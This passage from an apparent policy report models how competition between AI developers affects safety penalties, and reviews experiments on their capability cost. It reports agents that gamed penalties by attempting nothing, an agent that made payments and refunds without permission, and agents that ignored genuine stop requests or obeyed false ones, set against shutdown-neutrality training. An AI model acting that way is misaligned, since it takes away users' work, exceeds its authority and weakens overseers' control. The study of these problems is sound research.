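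Their airline customer-service test, again with a 4-billion-parameter model, gave a less favourable result. Training on outcomes alone raised the average reward from 0.09 to 0.50. Rules drawn from the airline's own policies, such as not modifying a basic-economy booking, raised it only from 0.10 to 0.35. General rules, such as confirming before acting, did much worse because the agent soon learned to avoid risky calls altogether. A 15-point loss in reward would be very hard to sustain in the game. At m = 0.4, it pushes the lower limit on d to almost 0.5 and the upper limit to 0.995.

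The largest loss of capability came in a separate theorem-proving test with a 30-billion-parameter model. Li and Shi penalised failed proof steps and gave no reward for finishing the proof. Success fell to practically zero in all three runs, because the agent could avoid every penalty by attempting nothing. No commercial developer would train an agent that way, but the result shows that c depends on the design of the whole reward as well as the strength of the penalty.

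The detector's accuracy also matters. In another test, a model judged its own violations, and about 6% of the cases it flagged were not violations. Violations stayed at 0.94 per attempt, compared with 0.38 under a fixed rule, and the self-judging agent solved no tasks.

Overman and Bayati measured how a penalty applied when the agent runs, rather than during training, affects its performance. For each of 300 software problems, an agent wrote a brief, a moderate and a thorough patch, and in about half the cases the thorough one contained a planted flaw. Ten weaker models reviewed the patches, and the system penalised patches whose reviews differed most from those of the brief patch. Without the penalty, the system solved 29.0% of the problems and accepted a flawed patch in 55.0% of cases. With the penalty and a 5% target for accepting flawed patches, it met the target but solved only 14.3%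 of the problems.

Much of that 14.7-point loss comes from the fallback being less thorough. The brief patch took one to four rounds of work and the thorough one took nine to twelve, so the cautious choice also had less work behind it. A developer with an equally thorough safe alternative would presumably lose less.

In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text adventure whose choices are labeled for ethical violations, some restraint did not lower the agent's reward, but further restraint did. Over ten runs, the unrestrained agent averaged a reward of 54.0 and a violation rate of 21.5%. Overman and Bayati cut the violation rate to 12.7% with a reward of 55.5. Cutting it further to 10.9% lowered the reward to 49.0, and cutting it to 6.2% lowered the reward to 39.5.

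These averages are noisy, but they suggest that performance falls more steeply as restraint gets stricter, rather than linearly, as the earlier extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model assumed. If so, a developer under pressure could recover most of the lost performance by giving up only the strictest part of its restraint. Competition would then leave agents with moderate penalties more often than with none.

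In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Alexander Kovalenko and Artem Redchych compared two ways of teaching caution to a 4-billion-parameter model. They first trained it on examples in which the agent asked before any irreversible action and made no unnecessary tool calls. Success rose from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of office tasks and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools the model had never seen.

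Part of this gain comes from the scoring, because a task counted as a success only if the agent also followed the safety rules. On a public test of tool use that does not score safety, accuracy rose from 21.9% to 26.6% in conversations with several turns but fell from 88.0% to 84.8% on one set of single requests. The model became less cautious in the unfamiliar shop, where it paid, cancelled or refunded without permission 24 times in 547 tasks, compared with 7 times before training.

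Training against bad actions, which is closer to a penalty, reduced capability far more. Kovalenko and Redchych tried three such methods and compared them with the same amount of extra training on good examples. Success stayed above 95% on familiar tasks but fell by 12 to 21 points in the shop. One method reduced the unauthorised actions from 24 to 5 but lowered success in the shop by 16.6 points.

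Some of the loss came from confusing good actions with bad ones. After training discouraged handling items one at a time when a single call would do, success at adding several products to a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%. Most of the discouraged actions were wasteful or mistaken, not dangerous, so the loss of 12 to 21 points can't be attributed to an impact penalty alone. The results still show that a developer could test a penalty on familiar tasks, find no loss, and discover one only when customers connect their own tools.

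### What interruption training has cost

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, measured how much capability agents lose when they are made neutral about how long they run. They trained small agents to collect coins on grids of up to 25 squares, each with a button that delays shutdown. Over a series of 32 attempts, the agent earns less for a coin if it keeps choosing the same run length. With two lengths available, for instance, it earns about 5% less on its second attempt if it repeats its first choice and about 5% more if it switches. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so it learns to pick a length at random and then collect what it can.

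The neutral agents outperformed agents trained in the ordinary way on 200 unseen grids. They collected 74% of the coin value available to them, while the ordinary agents collected 67% or 64%, depending on the learning algorithm. The ordinary agents did better on the grids used in training. Cullen and colleagues suggest that acting at random kept the neutral agents from memorising those grids, an advantage that might not carry over to systems with far more varied training.

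These scores count only the coins an agent could reach within the run length it chose. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press the button and collect one worth 4. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets 4. A neutral agent presses it half the time and gets 3 on average, yet both receive a perfect score. David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this loss is a high "safety tax", which grows without limit as longer runs become more valuable.

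Cullen and colleagues also tested a 3-billion-parameter language model on 1,000 written versions of the coin problem. The neutral model chose the longer run 436 times, while the ordinary model always chose it. Both models again had perfect scores, but given the range of coin values in the test, neutrality would have reduced the total by about 9%.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. They reply that, in environments that involve chance, neutral agents should work as hard as ordinary ones and treat the timing of shutdown as something they can't affect. A person certain that nothing could change the date of their death could still do good work. If this is right, neutrality makes an agent less capable only where prolonging a run is a legitimate part of the job, such as when it should move its work off a server that is about to restart.

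A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tested this prediction with two language models of 8 billion parameters. In each problem, delaying shutdown raised the model's expected score but lowered its score for any given run length. Training cut the average probability of choosing the delay from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in the other. Each time a model declined the delay, it gave up some expected score, so the safety gain in this test was also a loss of capability. One of the models also became reluctant to delay shutdown even when doing so was better on every measure.

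The main drawback of an interruption penalty for frontier agents would probably be that they obey false stop requests. Biyani and colleagues trained no models, but their tests suggest that the size of this problem depends heavily on the tools available to the agent. When the agents couldn't check who was giving orders, GPT-5.6-Sol obeyed 12 of 32 false stop requests. Fable 5 obeyed one, but it also ignored 23.0% of genuine requests on command-line tasks. When Fable 5 could check signatures, it ignored none of the genuine requests on those tasks. A developer that supplies such a check can penalise disobedience without teaching its agent to obey anyone who asks.

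With the check, both models failed to comply with at most 0.3% of genuine requests on each of two benchmarks. A stronger penalty would have little left to correct on those benchmarks, so there is little reason to expect it to reduce capability much.

### Budget penalties and negative costs

A budget penalty can help a developer compete, because an agent that does the same work in fewer steps is cheaper to run. Its effect on capability depends on which steps it discourages. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent with separate penalties for the number of tool calls and for repeated searches. Removing a repeated search should not reduce capability, but a penalty on every call may also discourage the one that would have found the answer.

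A penalty's effect also depends on the rest of the reward. *RetroAgent* (2026), a system that plans how to make a molecule from simpler ingredients, gives its agent 1 point for a complete plan, minus penalties for excessive searching and for long plans. An agent that searches but finds no complete plan gets −1. Since the search penalty applies only to successful attempts, the agent can't improve its reward by giving up early to avoid it.

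In Kovalenko and Redchych's online shop, training on efficient examples reduced output from 336 tokens per task to 121 while the success rate rose. By contrast, Overman and Bayati's brief patches solved 12.0% of the problems and their thorough ones solved 29.0%, which suggests roughly how much a severe limit on effort can reduce capability. The results presumably differ because more of the work in the shop was unnecessary.

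Savings can also make up for a lower success rate. Suppose an agent solves half its tasks, and a budget penalty lowers this to 40% but cuts the cost per attempt by two thirds. A customer can now make three attempts for the same money. If the attempts are independent and a test can show which ones worked, at least one succeeds 78% of the time. The customer would gain 28 points despite a capability cost of 10 points on the benchmark. When c is negative in this sense, both limits on d in the game fall below zero, so the developer keeps the penalty. Customer demand may offset the capability cost of other penalties too.

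### From small models to the frontier

Tests on small models could understate how much restraint reduces capability. An agent that solves a tenth of its tasks has few successes to lose and seldom finds a destructive shortcut that works, so penalizing shortcuts does little to lower its success rate. A stronger agent will find more shortcuts that work. Li and Shi expect their penalties to remain beneficial at higher success rates, and they call a test on a highly capable model an important next step.

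Small models could also overstate the capability loss, because they tend to learn a cruder lesson than intended. When Kovalenko and Redchych taught several models to decline tasks for which they lacked a tool, the smaller ones learned to do less in general. A 3-billion-parameter model went from 6.20 tool calls per task in the unfamiliar shop to 0.01, and its success rate there halved. A frontier model might learn the distinction properly, or find a safe way to get the same result. Because these effects would change the loss in opposite directions, the small-model results don't even show whether it rises or falls with scale.

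The capability loss from penalties is also hard to measure precisely. If two agents each solve about half their tasks, measuring the difference between them to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 19,000 independent tasks per agent, and more if separate training runs also vary. At d = 0.01 and m = 0.4, the largest loss that restraint can bear is a twentieth of a point, and measuring that would take nearly 8 million tasks per agent. A developer could not tell whether its penalties reduced capability by more than that, so it would have to decide based on what it believed about them.

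## Why cheaper restraint does not always reduce risk

In the basic race model, reducing the capability lost to restraint never reduces safety. In the earlier example with four developers, cutting that loss from 10 points to 5 raised restraint from half strength to full strength. But in a model that Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe set out in a 2022 working paper, finding penalties that take away less capability may not make a race safer.

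### The safety-performance tradeoff

Modeling Cooperation, which worked with Trager to turn the model into a web app, introduces it with a puzzle. Researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and every company and government learns the method. A few years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

The model's explanation uses a curve that shows the best performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. The curve slopes downward because a developer that accepts more danger can build a more capable system. Each developer chooses a point on the curve.

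A safety advance raises the curve, so a system with a given performance is now safer. Developers would keep the whole safety gain if they left performance unchanged. But the advance also makes it less dangerous to increase performance, and a developer that does so gains on its rivals. Each developer therefore moves along the new curve towards higher performance and lower safety. Taking more risk because something has become safer is called risk compensation. With seat belts and bicycle helmets, it usually cancels only part of the benefit, but in a race it can cancel all of it.

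A simple calculation, original to this report, shows the steps. Two equal developers compete for a prize worth 1, and enmity is 1. Each chooses how many points of performance, y, to add to an agent that would otherwise be harmless. If a developer wins, each point it added raises the chance of disaster by a, so its agent is safe with probability 1 − ay.

Suppose the chance of winning follows the ratio form with exponent r, applied to the added points. When both developers have chosen the same y, a small increase ε raises a developer's chance of winning by rε/(4y), and winning is worth 1 − ay. The increase also adds aε to the risk in the half of races that the developer would have won anyway. Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives

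ay = r/(r + 2)

The risk of disaster, on the left side, does not depend on *a*, because *a* does not appear on the right side. If an advance halves the danger of each point, both developers add twice as many points and the risk stays the same.

Under the logistic form, the same steps give 1 − ay = 2a/m, so halving a also halves the chance of a safe outcome. The table compares the two forms with r = 2 and m = 0.4, for an advance that lowers a from 10% to 5%.

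| | Ratio form | Logistic form |
|---|---|---|
| Before the advance | 5 points, 50% risk | 5 points, 50% risk |
| After, no limit on performance | 10 points, 50% risk | 15 points, 75% risk |
| After, at most 8 points possible | 8 points, 40% risk | 8 points, 40% risk |
| After, at most 5 points possible | 5 points, 25% risk | 5 points, 25% risk |

Even when the risk stays the same, the advance may benefit customers, who get a more capable agent. The developers gain nothing in this example because the prize is fixed and they still split it evenly.

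### When developers keep the safety gain

The last two rows of the table show the effect of what Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary, a level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. A developer already at the boundary cannot trade a safety gain for more performance, so the whole gain goes toward reducing risk.

A developer below the boundary may need several advances before it becomes any safer. With the ratio form and a limit of 8 points, reducing a from 10% to 6.25% leaves the risk at 50%, because both developers go from 5 points to 8. Only further reductions make either developer safer. In the web app, small safety insights also have no effect on total safety until the cost of alignment has fallen far enough for companies to reach the boundary.

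Companies that care little about safety are likely to be at the boundary already, so safety research helps most with them. Companies that hold back out of caution can respond to a safety advance by taking more risk, and only large advances are sure to make them safer. Modeling Cooperation notes that the model leaves out the possibility that a safety advance encourages researchers to push the boundary outwards. Companies at the boundary would then also offset some of the safety gain by taking more risk, though probably less than companies far below it.

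In Trager and colleagues' model, an advance can also raise total risk, as in the logistic column. Modeling Cooperation calls this an edge case that needs two restrictive assumptions: that the advance works at every level of performance, and that a particular formula determines who wins. It considers the combination highly unlikely in practice. In the calculation above, the increase in risk disappears if developers can add no more than 10 points.

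### Why the basic race model gives a different answer

In both models, reducing the performance lost to restraint makes an agent safer at any given level of performance. The models differ in how this changes the reward for taking risks.

In the basic race model, if full restraint lowers an agent's score by 10 points, a developer gains one point by giving up a tenth of that restraint. If full restraint lowers the score by only 5 points, the same cut gains half a point, so the developer has less reason to make it. The most dangerous agent a developer can build has no penalties, so its score is the same in both cases and it is no more attractive in the second.

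In the safety-performance model, the advance applies to the dangerous end of the curve, where an extra point of performance used to add 10% to the risk and now adds 5%. Developers can therefore gain more performance for the same added risk, so agents that would have been too dangerous to be worth releasing become worth releasing.

When safety penalties reduce performance less, the effect on risk depends on whether developers can use that gain to pursue performance that was previously too risky. Developers of AI agents can, because they choose how powerful an agent is, what it may access and how long it works unsupervised, as well as how strong to make its penalties. They could not if they only chose the strength of the penalties on a given agent.

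### Risk compensation without a rival

Competition is not necessary for risk compensation. Philip Trammell's *notes on risk compensation*, an essay from 2024, derives it for a single developer. Let w be the amount of safety work and y the capability the developer chooses, measured by its value to the developer. The system avoids catastrophe with probability exp(−y/w). If it does, the developer gets y + k, where k is how much better it considers having no AI than suffering a catastrophe. The developer's expected payoff is

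(y + k) · exp(−y/w)

and its best choice is y = w − k, or 0 if that is negative. When k is 0, y equals w and the risk is always 63%, however much safety work others have done.

When k is positive, which Trammell considers the more typical case, safety work can increase the risk. With k = 1 and a capability limit of 5, the developer builds nothing at w = 1, and the risk is zero. At w = 2 it builds a modest system with a 39% risk. The risk peaks at 57% at w = 6, where the developer reaches the capability limit, and falls to 34% at w = 12.

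Trammell thinks aviation followed a similar path. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes overall. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly. There is better evidence for strong risk compensation in NASCAR racing, where driving slightly faster can decide who wins.

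Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms has a related threshold. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the firms keep racing indefinitely if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high.

Trammell's model is more pessimistic about more-than-full compensation than Modeling Cooperation's, but it also relies on an advance that works at every level of capability. Trammell concludes that compensation is probably only partial in most cases, partly because developers take time to respond. One commenter doubted that the essay applied to AI at all, because companies were not holding back much for safety. Trammell agreed that this was largely true in 2024 but saw a good chance that it would change as systems became more valuable and more dangerous.

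Developers may also respond in the opposite way. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that a reasonable developer may spend more on safety as its systems become more capable, because it values further usefulness less. A safety advance can have the same effect by letting a developer reach a given performance with less danger. This is more plausible for a developer with a comfortable lead than for one in a close race, where a little more performance may decide who wins.

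### Cheaper compute and the safety tax

Developers also need compute to make agents both capable and safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies the effects of changes in the price of compute. It uses alignment researcher Paul Christiano's term "safety tax" for the capability developers give up for safety.

Each developer in their model buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

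performance: p = B · Xₚ^β

safety: s = A · Xₛ^α · p^(−θ)

Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of compute a developer uses for performance and for safety. A and B measure how productive that compute is, and α and β measure how fast the results grow as the developer uses more of it. s is the odds against that developer causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. θ is the strength of the safety tax. When θ is 1, doubling performance halves s unless the developer uses more compute for safety. When θ is negative, better performance makes safety easier.

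A developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' total performance. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, while in another version only the winner can. In both versions, a disaster harms every developer and nobody gets the prize.

Jensen and colleagues could not solve these equations by hand, so they used a computer to search for Nash equilibria. The program starts with a guess at each developer's spending, then repeatedly calculates each developer's best response to the others' previous choices until the choices stop changing. Jensen and colleagues tested each general claim on a finite set of parameter values, so they describe their results as robust observations about the model rather than mathematical proofs.

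When the developers are identical, cheaper compute reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β and increases it if θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer doubles its spending on both performance and safety. At θ = 2, its odds of safety fall by 29%, because the extra performance lowers them more than the extra safety spending raises them. At θ = 0.5, the odds rise by 19%. Nobody has measured θ for restraint penalties. It could be high if stronger agents find more harmful shortcuts that a penalty has to rule out.

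Jensen and colleagues studied subsidies that give particular developers a discount on compute, which they can use for either safety or performance. A small discount for one developer can reduce safety by intensifying the race. A large enough discount makes a safe outcome almost certain, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. This second result holds only if the prize is fixed. If developers also value performance for its own sake, the favoured one has a reason to keep increasing performance.

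Giving discounts to careful developers does not reliably reduce risk. Jensen and colleagues modeled a half-price discount given either to a careful developer, which thought safety was hard to achieve, or to a rival that thought it was easy. When only the winner could cause a disaster, helping the careful developer was better if the two disagreed enough about how hard safety was, but sometimes worse if they disagreed less. When any developer could cause a disaster, even a large disagreement did not guarantee that helping the careful one was better. A discount can push the other developer to skimp on safety to keep up, and a careless developer tends to skimp more.

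*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the research by one of its authors, concludes that changing prices alone is not especially promising. Discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. For safety penalties, the discount would depend on how the trained agent behaves, because a developer could use free compute with no conditions attached to make the agent more capable.

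### A better impact measure and wider permissions

Suppose the impact penalty on a coding agent takes away 10 points because it also penalizes harmless changes, such as creating temporary files. Competition has led developers to train with the penalty at half strength. Researchers then find a measure that ignores harmless changes and takes away only 5 points. Developers return to full strength, as the basic race model predicts, and unwanted deletions fall from two per 1,000 sessions to one.

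Until now the agent has worked on a copy of the customer's code, where a bad deletion takes an hour to repair. Because bad deletions are now rarer, one developer lets its agent work on live systems, where it can install its own fixes and complete more tasks. A bad deletion there takes five hours to repair. The expected repair time per 1,000 sessions had fallen from two hours to one, but it is now five, even though the penalty is still at full strength and the agent still makes half as many bad deletions as before.

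In this example, the better measure reduces total damage only if each deletion does less than twice as much damage under the wider permissions. If the agent already had access to live systems, the developer would have no wider permissions to give it, and the customer would keep the whole gain.

The gain is also more likely to last if the new measure works only where the agent already operates. Trammell recommends safety work that makes existing systems safer but helps less with the more capable ones that developers are holding back. A measure that recognises harmless changes in a project folder but not in a live database would reduce damage without giving developers more reason to grant database access. The recommendation is awkward because an agent that does get database access needs a good measure there more than anywhere else.

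Companies give agents more freedom when safeguards improve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes replacing most requests for a user's permission with an automated check that blocks dangerous actions. The check operates while the agent is running, so it is not a training penalty, but it also allows a company to give agents more freedom. Business customers who adopted it completed about 25% more code changes.

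Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 2.4% of those with the automated check contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. These figures do not support full risk compensation, though they leave out any harm from the extra work that agents now do, and the two groups of users may have differed. Users had already been giving their agents a lot of freedom. They approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. Many users were therefore close to a performance boundary for permissions, so they had less additional freedom to give their agents when a better safeguard became available.

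Evidence from whole models is harder to interpret. In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said the model appeared to be its best-aligned so far and that people used it more autonomously than any earlier one. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic also considered it to pose the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models. Anthropic compared it to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice. But Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, so people might have given it more autonomy even if it had been no better aligned.

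Compensation raises risk the most when a developer overestimates how well its safeguard works. In Trammell's model with k = 0 and no limit on capability, a developer that thinks its safety work is twice as effective as it is chooses twice as much capability, and the risk rises from 63% to 86%. A developer could make this mistake if an agent's trained caution fails with unfamiliar tools.

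## The prize for being first and the number of rivals

The keep-or-drop game between two developers assumed full enmity, meaning that the developer that comes second gets nothing, as it would in a disaster. Few companies are in that position, because most lose only some of their customers when a rival releases a better agent. How many they keep affects how much restraint they can exercise.

### What the runner-up keeps

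If a disaster is worth 0 to a developer, winning is worth W and coming second is worth L, then

e = 1 − L/W

In a winner-take-all market, L is 0, so e is 1. It is 0.57 if the winner earns 7 and the runner-up 3, and 0.33 if they earn 6 and 4.

A shared market can put as much pressure on developers to drop safety penalties as a winner-take-all market. Suppose customers divide between two agents according to the logistic formula, so that a developer that drops the penalties gets 73% of the market instead of a 73% chance of the whole market. If the developer cares only about expected profit, it gains the same amount from dropping them in either case. Enmity falls only if the runner-up has income that doesn't depend on who is ahead and that a disaster would also destroy, such as income from long contracts or an unrelated business.

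A bigger prize raises enmity (e) if only the winner gets it. For a company whose existing business is worth 10 and would survive defeat but not a disaster, e is 1/3 if the winner gets an extra 5 and 0.9 if the winner gets an extra 90. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses this structure in its main calibration. The prize there is worth three times the business that each lab keeps even if it loses, which corresponds to an e of 0.75.

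In the keep-or-drop game, the lower limit on d is proportional to enmity. Both developers can keep their penalties in equilibrium as long as d, the chance that a winner without penalties causes a disaster, is at least

e(1 − exp(−mc))/2

Solving for c gives the largest capability loss at which mutual restraint holds. With d = 0.1 and m = 0.4, that loss is 0.56 points at e = 1, 1.3 points at e = 0.5 and 4.0 points at e = 0.25. At e = 0.2 or below, mutual restraint holds however large the loss, because even a developer certain to win by dropping its penalties would risk more than it would gain.

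### Splitting resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that harms every firm no matter which one causes it. The paper focuses on conditional risk, the chance of doom once some firm reaches AGI.

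They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed, which raises both total speed and conditional risk. They also find that the firms' expected payoff from achieving AGI is positive below a critical market size and negative above it, but that the firms race even when it is negative.

An example much cruder than their model, and not taken from it, shows how such results can arise. Each of n equal firms puts a share x of its resources into speed. Its chance of reaching AGI in a given year is proportional to the amount it puts into speed, and if it gets there first, the chance of doom is x. A safe winner gets a payoff of 1, its rivals get 0, and every firm gets -1 if doom occurs. Firms discount the future at 5% a year, and if the whole industry's resources went into speed, AGI would arrive at a rate of 60% a year.

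A win is worth 1 − 2x on average, so a firm's prospects of winning contribute x(1 − 2x) to its payoff. A little more speed changes this by 1 − 4x. The firm also gives something up when it wins, because the race ends and with it whatever the firm could expect from continuing. If U is its expected payoff from the race, its best choice satisfies

1 − 4x = U

When more firms share the pool, each is less likely to win but still bears the full loss from doom, so U falls and x rises.

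| Firms | Speed share, which equals the chance of doom | Average value of AGI to each firm when it arrives | Chance of doom if every firm has twice the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7% | 0.73 | 10.9% |
| 2 | 21.9% | 0.17 | 21.2% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 0 | 25.0% |
| 6 | 28.1% | −0.16 | 28.7% |

The critical size here is three firms. With six, each firm's expected payoff is −0.12, and all six would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that dropped out while the other five kept racing would get −0.21, because it would still face the danger and could no longer win. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda also explains that firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they take part, so they may as well try to win.

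The critical size depends on how large the loss from doom is relative to the prize for winning. If each firm loses L times the prize in a doom outcome, the critical size in this example is 2 + 1/L. That is 12 firms if the loss is a tenth of the prize, and 2.1 if it is ten times the prize.

The last column of the table shows why extra resources, which always bring AGI sooner, can either raise or lower the risk. With two firms, AGI's arrival is good for each firm on average, so bringing it closer gives each more to lose from haste, and both shift towards safety. With six firms, its arrival is bad for each firm on average, so bringing it closer makes each more eager to at least win the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect reverses in the same way at their critical size. In the example, though, resources matter much less than the number of firms, since doubling resources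 changes the risk by less than three percentage points, while going from one firm to six doubles it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models firms that race at an expected loss. Each firm can invest in AGI now or later, and in a "suicide region" competition forces firms to deploy as fast as possible despite this expected loss. The paper concludes that racing is then the only rational strategy, even if the catastrophe would be existential.

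That conclusion does not hold in every race. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms each decide when to stop developing a technology. When the risk is high compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if its rival does. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately and each knows the other is rational, they develop the technology only to a limited extent.

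### Policies that change the race

Because the effect of resources changes sign, limits on computing power do not always help. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such limits can be harmful when there are few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities.

They also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer course, because its rivals slow down in response. In the two-firm example, if one firm commits to a speed share of 18%, its rival drops from 21.9% to 21.0%, and the first firm ends up slightly better off. If it commits to 10%, the rival drops only to 19.1%, and the first firm loses more from its lower chance of winning than it gains in safety.

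A public project that puts safety ahead of speed can also help, partly by making private firms more cautious. Each of these policies improves welfare only in some circumstances. In the model, a limit on everyone relieves each company of the pressure to keep up, which is one reason companies might ask for regulation while spending billions on the race.

Restraint penalties fit this model only loosely, since they reduce performance rather than use up part of a budget. But a developer can often recover the lost performance with more compute, for example by training longer until the agent finds a safe way to do the task. If the model still applies, a developer with one or two rivals would use some of any extra compute for this, while a developer with many rivals would use more of it to get ahead.

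### Whether more rivals always make things worse

The keep-or-drop game gives the same answer as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues when it has more than two players. With n equal developers, and the logistic formula extended to all of them, mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if d is at least

e(1 − 1/n)(1 − exp(−mc))

At full enmity and mc = 1, the limit is 0.32 for two developers, 0.42 for three and 0.47 for four, and it never exceeds 0.63, so the first few rivals add most of the pressure. With n developers, one that keeps its penalties wins one time in n, so it risks less by dropping them as n grows.

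In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan assumes that each new lab brings its own compute instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. Gan measures pressure by how much a month's delay must reduce danger before a lab will accept it. In the calibrated scenario, a lab with one rival accepts the delay if it lowers the total danger over the whole race by 0.05. A lab with two rivals requires a reduction of 0.083, and a lab with three requires 0.106. Labs put 11% of their compute into capability research when they have one rival, 50% when they have two, and 95%, the most the model allows, when they have three.

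These figures assume that the number of labs does not affect the industry's total danger at a given pace. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, competitive pressure peaks at three labs and then falls, because the business each lab keeps whether or not it wins grows relative to its share of the prize. Individual labs may then slow down as others enter. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because more labs could cause a catastrophe.

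Polborn's earlier model, in which the loosest restrictions determine everyone's risk, gives the opposite result. Competitors are most reckless when there are only two, and adding more makes the safest equilibrium safer. Polborn explains that when there are many competitors, a slightly stronger product is less likely to change who wins. The fear of catastrophe doesn't shrink as competitors enter. In the earlier example, where winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe and the exponent is 3, the chance of catastrophe falls from 6.7% with two competitors to 6.1% with three.

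This result depends on a small prize. In Polborn's condition for an equilibrium, the pressure to loosen restrictions is proportional to

(n − 1)v/(n(n + v))

where v is the value of winning compared with that of avoiding a catastrophe. If v is less than 1, the pressure falls when a third player joins. If v is more than 1, it rises. In terms of enmity, which equals v/(1 + v) here, the dividing line is e = 0.5. A third developer could thus make a race safer if each cared more about avoiding a disaster than about beating the others, and more dangerous if the prize mattered more.

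### Giving part of the prize away

If a large prize for the winner weakens restraint, developers could agree in advance to shrink the prize. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which companies promise to donate much of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Bova and colleagues added such a clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

The winner donates a share τ of the prize. Donation enmity, written e_w here, measures how little the companies value these donations. At e_w = 0.4, they consider a donated prize 40% as bad as a disaster, so each donated dollar is worth 60 cents to them. Since the loser values the donations as much as the winner does, the clause narrows the gap between winning and losing. It has two effects:

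- It multiplies every payoff by 1 − τe_w, which does not change anyone's choices.
- It multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τe_w), which makes restraint easier.

The prisoner's dilemma from the keep-or-drop game, with mc = 1 and d = 0.2, shows the effect. Without a clause, enmity is 1. If e_w is 0.4, a pledge of 62.5% reduces enmity to 0.5, and a pledge of 85% to 0.23. The table gives one developer's expected payoff, including the value it places on the donations. Applying the clause to this game extends the published work.

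| Choices | No clause | 62.5% pledge | 85% pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their penalties | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| It drops, the rival keeps | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| It keeps, the rival drops | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Both drop | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The smaller pledge turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A developer does best by keeping its penalties if it thinks its rival is at least 56% likely to do the same. Under the larger pledge, keeping them is best whatever the rival does. The developers then get 0.59 each instead of the 0.40 they would get without a clause, even though the winner gives away most of the prize.

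Bova and colleagues find that companies in the basic race model often gain by joining too. In a race between two companies with µ = 2, e = 0.5 and public capabilities, the risk of disaster without a clause is 23% and each company's expected payoff is 0.58. If both pledge the entire prize, neither has any reason to cut safety and each gets 1 − e_w, so both gain if e_w is below about 0.42. With five companies, the limit rises to about 0.67. Companies would then sign even if they preferred a rival's win to giving the prize away, because the race without a clause is so dangerous.

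No company would want to be the only one to sign, so Bova and colleagues have the clause take effect only if every competitor has signed.

A company that already knows it is ahead can also have reason to join a clause. Suppose close competition would force the leader down to a safety level of 0.5, and e_w is 0.4. With a pledge of 62.5%, the leader can choose full safety and still win, which raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.75. A leader so far ahead that it would be fully safe anyway gains nothing by joining.

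Enforcement is a serious weakness, since a company that earned such profits might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. The clause also does little if companies don't value the donations. At e_w = 1, enmity does not change unless they pledge the whole prize.

The larger difficulty for restraint penalties is that a windfall clause covers only extraordinary profits. A developer that weakens an impact penalty to win next year's business customers is competing for ordinary revenue, which the clause does not cover. The clause would matter mainly for penalties on very capable agents, where developers expect both an enormous prize and a shared disaster.

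Low enmity between developers may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. In Polborn's example, enmity is only 0.09, but with an exponent of 30 the chance of catastrophe is about 42%. A developer may take large risks for a small prize when any competitor can cause the disaster and a slight lead nearly always wins.

### Whether the prize is real

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that anyone should want to race for the prize. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about powerful states, they doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, e is lower than supporters of racing assume.

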